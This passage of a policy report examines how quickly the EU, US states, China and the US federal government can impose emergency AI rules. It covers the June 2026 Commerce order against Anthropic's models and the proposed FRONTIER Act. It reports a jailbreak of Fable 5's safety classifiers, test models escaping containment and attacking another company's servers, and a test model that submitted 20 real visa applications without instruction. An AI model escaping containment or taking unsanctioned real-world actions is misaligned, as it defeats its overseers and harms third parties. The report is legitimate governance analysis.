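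The one remaining binding route is for the Commission to adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55. It may do so if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, after a committee of national representatives has considered the draft rules. The committee normally needs the draft at least 14 days before it meets. This could be faster than a delegated act, and the rules would bind Birch as well as Alder. However, the AI Office may be reluctant to find its own code inadequate over one missing test.

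### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, an independent scientific panel may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The university team that tested Alder's model could take its evidence to the panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for alerts from the expert panel. A simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert, or 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only on the day the alert is complete. The Office must inform the board of member states before it takes action.

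The AI Office must consider the evidence in an alert, but it doesn't have to act on the model. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing a systemic risk, however much computation was used to train it, under Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 52*). For a small but dangerous model, that would be much quicker than lowering the computation threshold for all models.

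The alerts were meant to be most useful in the year before August 2026, when the Act's duties for models applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models during this gap. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until the gap was nearly over, so nobody could have sent an alert for about ten of the twelve months. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the appointments on 2 June.

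The AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 and suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, describes these questions and mentions no alert. The panel may have issued one that was not announced, but the Commission did not need an alert because it can open an inquiry on its own initiative.

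### Orders to a single developer

Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission act against one developer in stages. It can demand documents and information, evaluate the model, and then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

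A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure on it. EU product-safety rules, which the AI Act applies to model developers, let officials skip this step when the matter is urgent. So European law makes an exception for urgent cases when the Commission issues an order to a single developer, but not when it amends a rule that applies to all developers.

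The summer's containment failures were the first test of these powers. The Commission could enforce the rules for models only from 2 August. It first demanded information within weeks of the incidents, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

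Part of the difficulty is that the Act may not cover models that escape a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The companies could argue that this exemption covers an escaped test model, and the Commission could answer that once a model attacks another company's servers, this is no longer only a laboratory test. If the companies are right, closing the gap would require an amendment that could not be made through a delegated act.

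*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several organisations and researchers ask the Commission to go further and use every step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to verify what developers say about their own computation and test results. The known breaches were over by the time the Commission asked about them, so its five months without an order, though seemingly slow, are weak evidence of how it would handle an attack that was still under way.

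The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office power over many AI systems that run on their developer's own model, such as a company's chatbot. The AI Office can have these systems withdrawn or recalled, and can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. A national regulator that suspects a breach must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

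### Eight months for the Digital Omnibus

The EU has to legislate when neither a delegated act nor an order is enough. The Digital Omnibus is a recent example of how long that takes. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards for meeting those duties were late, and companies would otherwise have had to comply without them.

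The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on 20 January, and two advisory bodies followed in March and May. Parliament voted on 16 June. A note by the Council of the EU (2026) records that two committee chairs presented a single compromise amendment to reach agreement at first reading. Two political groups tabled 14 further amendments. The law entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication instead of the usual 20.

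The law entered into force 250 days after it was proposed and six days before the deadline. Parliament voted fairly late in the process, but the remaining formalities still took 41 days. At the median pace of 2026, leading AI labs would have released about five frontier models over those 250 days.

Eight months is fast for the EU, which took more than three years to adopt the original AI Act. But lawmakers had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because missing the deadline would have imposed costs on companies across Europe on a known date. They also agreed on the main aim of loosening the timetable. A proposal to tighten the rules for a few powerful companies might attract more opposition, unless a serious attack had already happened.

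### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same law also tightened the rules. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. X restricted the feature within days, and the Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms later that month.

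The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not mention realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. Parliament and the Council added a ban on both during their negotiations, because a delegated act cannot extend the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The final text refers to an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition".

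A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for making such images. It also breaks the ban if it sells a system without reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without significant technical changes. The ban does not stop developers from building image generators in general. People who use a system professionally are liable only if they use it to make such images. Developers can choose between safeguards such as filtering training data, refusing requests and checking output.

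The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal began and more than four months after the law entered into force. Two governments had blocked Grok within about two weeks, but each order protected only people in one country, and only from one product.

Lawmakers used some of the time to settle difficult details. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or edits that don't increase nudity, and it allows for medical images of patients who cannot consent. A ban drafted in a week might have prohibited some of these by mistake. But the ban moved this quickly only because a suitable bill was already before Parliament. If the scandal had broken in August 2026, the Commission would have had to draft a new proposal first.

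The same structure would work for the danger from Alder's model. A law could forbid developers from releasing a model that foreseeably lets strangers take over industrial equipment, unless it has reasonable safeguards.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 sets its computation threshold in the statute, along with the $500 million annual revenue threshold above which a developer has further duties. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to these definitions once a year, but it cannot make them. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may make regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's, but it cannot add a new kind of reportable incident. California's procedure for emergency regulations is therefore of almost no use for changing SB 53's rules quickly.

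The Legislature can act quickly if enough members agree. An urgency statute takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house and a statement of why it is urgent. Legislators normally have to wait 30 days after a bill is introduced before acting on it, though they often avoid the wait by replacing the text of an older bill. The final text must also be public for 72 hours before the vote, unless the governor waives this requirement in an emergency. In March 2020, legislators passed emergency COVID-19 bills in a day. They are away from the capital for several months each year, but the governor can call them back.

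New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments in 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. The amended act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it make rules, so New York may be able to use its emergency rulemaking procedure. A rule requiring extra information from developers, or clarifying which incidents they must report, would be fairly easy to defend. The office could not lower the act's computation threshold or ban a release, because the act does not give it those powers.

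New York's legislators can also change the act itself within a day or two. Bills must normally be on members' desks for three days before a vote, but the governor can waive this with a "message of necessity". Legislators used this route in January 2013 to pass a gun law the day after its introduction. The law did not exempt police officers from its limit on magazine size, and it allowed only seven-round magazines, which few manufacturers made. Legislators had to revise it within months.

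Any change to the text of Illinois's SB 315 must pass the General Assembly, which has to read a bill on three different days in each house. A bill that passes after 31 May cannot take effect before June of the next year unless three-fifths of each house vote for an earlier date. Where a statute leaves details to an agency, Illinois law allows the agency to adopt emergency rules that last up to 150 days. The agency generally cannot adopt the same emergency rule twice within 24 months, so it has to prepare a permanent replacement. This limit is stricter than New York's, which allows renewals.

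### China's emergency guidelines

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has issued a practice guide on emergencies involving generative AI for companies that offer such services. It grades incidents by severity and describes how a company should prepare, monitor its service, respond and review what went wrong. Practice guides are advisory, so a company does not break the law just by ignoring this one. The guide also does not give any official the power to change a rule.

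China's binding AI duties come mainly from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued. The agencies published a draft in April 2023 and the final text in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft. The agencies could move faster in an emergency. Their rules normally take effect 30 days after publication, but may apply at once if national security is at stake or if a delay would hinder their implementation.

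Advisory documents can still have practical force. Many public AI services must register with the authorities before launch, and officials use a recommended national standard to judge their safety. Officials could revise that standard to require, in effect, a new test without amending the *Interim Measures*. Developers would find it hard to challenge such a change, since the standard is not formally binding. The authorities can also order an individual company to suspend its service.

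### The fastest route for four changes

The table assumes that officials and legislators want to act. It covers changes for all developers unless it says otherwise.

| | New testing duty | Lower coverage threshold | New reportable event | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Common rules under Article 55, if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate: weeks at best. Otherwise legislation: about eight months | Delegated act: three to six months after adoption, or sooner if Parliament and Council both agree | Legislation: about eight months | Legislation: about eight months. For one model, an order: no minimum period if urgent |
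| California | Urgency statute: days, with two-thirds of each house | Urgency statute | Urgency statute | Urgency statute |
| New York (from January 2027) | Statute with a message of necessity: a day or two | Statute with a message of necessity | Emergency rule, if within the new office's powers: on filing. Otherwise statute | Statute with a message of necessity |
| Illinois | Statute: several days, with three-fifths of each house after 31 May | Statute | Statute, or an emergency rule if the legislature has delegated the decision | Statute |
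| China | Revised standard for registration, or an agency rule: possibly on publication | No computation threshold; an agency rule could widen coverage | Agency rule: possibly on publication | Agency rule: possibly on publication. For one service, an order to suspend it |

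## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and later executive action

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours by sending their developer, Anthropic, a letter under export control law, although no federal agency has clear authority over the release of frontier models. Over the following months, the administration also tried a voluntary review, an industry accord and a reporting duty for every developer, all without new legislation.

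### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

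Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

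On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June the department withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The letter lifting the controls warned that they could return if "circumstances change", according to the website Noqta.

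### How serious the jailbreak was

The government disclosed no specific threat. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of its position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

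Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that experts already knew about. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. It reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

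Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check, while Sacks's is not. Anthropic's claim is fairly good evidence of what the jailbreak had done so far, but weaker evidence of what it might have led to. Fable 5 had the full abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Officials could reasonably have feared that one gap in the safeguards would lead to a bigger one.

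The two sides also had no common scale for severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low for added ability. A scale written by developers needs outside review, but officials and the company could have used even a rough one to see where they disagreed.

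### The "is informed" letter

Export controls usually work through published rules and lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also confidentially inform an individual company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

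Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two authorities the department cited. One was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This fits poorly with an order that covered the citizens of every foreign country, and the department did not explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for an allied government, lost access while it was evaluating the two models.

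The other authority, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits better because a new frontier model is plainly an emerging technology. But the statute is part of export control law, so the department still had to show that letting someone use the models was an export.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and only the answer travels to Canada. Sending the weights abroad would probably be an export of technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department therefore has a good case for requiring a licence for foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

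Its case is much weaker for ordinary users, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The department could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that an engineer can, with much labor, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does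 not make a chat a controlled release.

Under another theory, the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes, such as help with controlled tools for cyberattacks. That could justify a licence requirement for dangerous answers, but the June letter required a licence for the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

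The House also seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This does not prove that the department lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. But the bureau's own chip rule of November controls chip shipments and does not classify renting computing power as an export.

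Rozenshtein called the legal basis "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the letter was public. The later analysis, written when the citations were available, found it "novel and uncertain". The second judgement seems to fit the ban on ordinary users better.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order covered them directly. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

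Export controls are exempt from consultation, so Legion could not easily win by objecting that there had been none. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

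The court does not appear to have ruled on Legion's lawsuit. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted and may have left the court nothing to decide. An order that lasts less than three weeks will often end before a judge can review it. Without a ruling, the department could send a similar letter, and the next developer would have no precedent to rely on.

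### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set out a gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

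In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) calls the order a textbook example of soft law, guidance that officials cannot enforce directly. Formally, a company that ignores it risks only its reputation. But on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

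Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which supports this reading. OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government and might have agreed to a delay anyway. Still, what happened to Anthropic may discourage other developers from refusing such requests.

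The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and it was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers. But a company that has not seen the framework cannot tell whether its next model will fall under it, and the public cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

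### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's containment failures, the administration turned from individual companies to the whole industry. In September it released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (its preferred term for AI), which the heads of several AI companies signed. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the accord says companies should have rigorous internal controls to find and fix problems quickly. The accord has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

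On 4 October Trump announced a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

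### Visa applications from a test model

The force's first action came before that meeting. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form as a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The model sent one in May and the other 19 in August.

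Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on Thursday 8 October. The next day the force said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. It named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

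The demand applied to every developer, so it looked more like an emergency amendment than the June letter did. But the force issued it as a statement to a news outlet and published no rule. Companies could not have known which events to report or in how much detail. The force did not put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a reporting process until its meeting the following week.

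On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, one of which is to notify the government. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The visa applications would probably count, although a company could argue that 20 useless forms were not significant. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, so a jailbreak would generally not count, and the finding that led to the June order might not either.

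The force changed its approach at a meeting on 12 November, when it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily reported critical incidents. Officials said the existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing information, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Agencies may apply this guidance at different speeds, and it cannot protect companies from private lawsuits or state regulators.

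The new approach is probably better while nobody has defined the duty to report. Anthropic had reported itself and received a public warning that officials would not tolerate "delayed notification". After that, the next company with an embarrassing incident might have kept quiet. But relief from liability does not define what companies should report either. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding for themselves at the end of November what to report, when and how.

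The accord may yet gain some legal weight. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. The department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, but its memo cites the accord's call for internal controls. If a company neglects those controls and later faces a criminal investigation, prosecutors could count that against it, even though its promise under the accord was nonbinding.

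### From signal to expiry in 2026

The administration acted quickly on both signals, but it left out or postponed most of the steps that should follow one.

| Step | June order | October reporting demand |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Anthropic's disclosure of visa applications |
| Assessment | Hours of talks before the order, then two weeks of joint review | One day, with no published findings |
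| Trigger | No published condition | No published condition |
| Instrument | Licence requirement for one company's models | Public statement to all developers |
| Duration | Open-ended | Open-ended |
| Outcome | Withdrawn after 18 days, in return for commitments | Liability relief for voluntary reports, after about five weeks |

The June signal worked well. It came from a company that knew the model but had not built it, and it reached the government within three days of release. The assessment was the weakest step, because Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together only after the models were offline. If they had first spent a day running the same tasks on other models, they could have checked Anthropic's main argument before hundreds of millions of users lost access.

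Export law was also poorly suited to the risk, because it let the department restrict access by nationality, while the danger came from what the model might do for anyone who knew the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British security researcher was legally barred from it. Officials wanted a better classifier as the safeguard, and they obtained it by bargaining over the ban.

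The order did not change any rule for other developers. Targeting one company made sense if Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, as the government claimed, but the public has seen no evidence that it was. Anthropic said rival models could do the same things, in which case attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline.

### Whether the order was justified

The best argument for the order is that officials had a credible warning about a very capable model and no power designed for acting on it. Ordinary rulemaking would have taken months. Politico, as cited by the Atlantic Council, reported that an unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort" and said the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. If that account is right, Anthropic had some chance to respond before the letter arrived, though not a formal hearing. The government also reversed itself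 in less than three weeks, far sooner than CISA closed its old directives or TSA replaced its pipeline rules. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

The procedure was bad, even though the order was quickly reversed. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a transparent and fair statutory process. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and no published standard specified what the company had to fix. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate in private while its main product was offline, and it accepted commitments about future models that went well beyond the jailbreak. Other developers still do not know what would lead to a similar order. The secrecy also made it hard to rule out retaliation, since a judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism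 (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

A short restriction on Fable 5 might have been defensible if officials had told Anthropic their reasons, set an end date and tested the claim about other models immediately. None of these steps would have delayed the first response by more than a few hours. The Atlantic Council suggests that such orders should expire after 30 days without new evidence. That limit would not have ended this order sooner, but Anthropic would have known on 12 June how long it could hold out.

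## Emergency powers proposed for frontier AI

Several American proposals, none yet enacted, would write into law a power like the one the Commerce Department improvised in June. Most would let officials stop a dangerous model quickly but would do much less to speed up changes to the rules that bind every developer.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By then 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking consensus and the president as opposed to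 regulation.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The July text remains useful because it sets out an emergency power in full.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

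Section 8 of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

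- It gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This requirement adds little because it applies to the risk, not the harm. Alder's model puts water plants at risk from the day of its release, even if nobody attacks one for years. The Secretary could therefore act on a capability finding without waiting for an attack. That is sensible, but it means the word "imminent" protects developers less than it seems to.

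The required scale of harm is a stricter limit. Poisoning a city's water could easily injure more than 50 people, while cutting off a village's supply for a day probably would not. Ten small attacks on ten villages could not be added together to meet the threshold, because the harm must come from a single incident.

The bill is unclear about a danger that several models share. Anthropic argued in June that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Under the bill, a developer in that position could argue that its model's help with a cyber weapon was already publicly available. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can find the information somewhere other than in a foundation model, so the government could argue that a rival's model doesn't count as a public source.

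### How a danger reaches the Secretary

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations to assess developers' safeguards. A developer would have to hire one only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Probably about five companies meet both thresholds.

If a verifier finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the verifier reaches that conclusion, so time spent investigating beforehand does not count. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

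Safeguards are adequate under the bill if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might therefore decide not to refer a dangerous model because it is extremely useful. The Secretary's test does not mention benefits, so the Secretary could restrict a model that the verifier had found acceptable.

Verifiers would have good reason to report problems, even though developers would hire them. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If a verifier concluded that new information undermined an earlier assessment, it would have to send a further report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days.

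If Alder were a smaller company, it would have no verifier. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, which under this bill include any theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. But the university team's discovery is not a critical safety incident, and nobody would have a duty to refer it to the Secretary, so the team would have to persuade an official to take an interest.

Part of this system may take effect without legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

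### An order against Alder

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on 1 March. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it takes effect on delivery. The Secretary must normally give Alder a chance to respond and fix the problem first. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give Alder that chance promptly afterwards. The order must describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it. Four congressional committees receive a copy within three days.

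Alder has until 11 March to request an expedited hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The government must show Alder all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Anthropic had no such right in June. However, the bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

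The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. The Secretary can replace it before then with a final order, which needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days, in this case until mid-July. The Secretary may renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

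Before making the written finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published. This gives the department an incentive not to publish any, because without published methods it doesn't have to do the assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing them.

### Partial restrictions and copied weights

An order under the FRONTIER Act can be much narrower than a shutdown. It can restrict particular users or uses, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. Alder, for example, might have to refuse work on industrial equipment from people it had not identified, but could serve everyone else as before. Narrower orders help address a common objection to shutdown powers, which is that people depend on these models. Switching off Alder's model would also cut off the offices that use it every day, and perhaps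 the engineers who repair water plants.

But the Secretary does not have to choose the narrow version. CISA must use the least intrusive means in its emergency directives, while the FRONTIER Act places no equivalent duty on the Secretary when first issuing an order. The Act does require the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent the imminent risk. Alder could apply for this and would get an answer within 14 days, though its customers might lose access in the meantime.

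Copied weights are a harder problem. An order covers modified versions of the named model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. If Alder had published its weights, a stranger running a copy would have no duty to stop. Someone who had stolen the weights would ignore the order anyway. The order could still prevent Alder from distributing more copies, but it could not recall those already in circulation.

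The power is therefore most useful before release. It covers a developer's training and internal use of a model, so the Secretary could act while the weights were still on the company's servers. The government would first have to know about the danger, which is why the referral duty matters.

Section 8 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also exclude a model trained with less compute that had the same dangerous ability, unless that model derived from one named in an order.

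### When a court can intervene

Before a final order, a court could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer would apparently have no other way to challenge it. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill might never come before a judge.

Congress has a reason to keep courts out at first, since an injunction could put a dangerous model back online while lawyers argued about the evidence. But a judge could review an order within two weeks and leave it in force during the case. Forty-five days is nearly as long as the median gap between a leading lab's releases in 2026. The blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead require officials to go to court after 72 hours. That protects developers much better, although three days is very little time to assemble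 technical evidence about a new ability.

After a final order, a developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. The smallest company in the top tier has average revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would exceed its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 7% of daily revenue. That company's executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, which is up to 10 years in prison.

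### An exclusive power

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for that reason under any other authority would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. If Section 8 had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls to address such a risk.

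Officials might get around the clause by giving a different reason. In a future letter, they could cite military-intelligence uses, as in the June letter, and never mention catastrophe. The clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on such a risk, so a judge could question whether the official reason was the real one, but the developer would need evidence of the real reason.

### Why the bill cannot quickly change the rule

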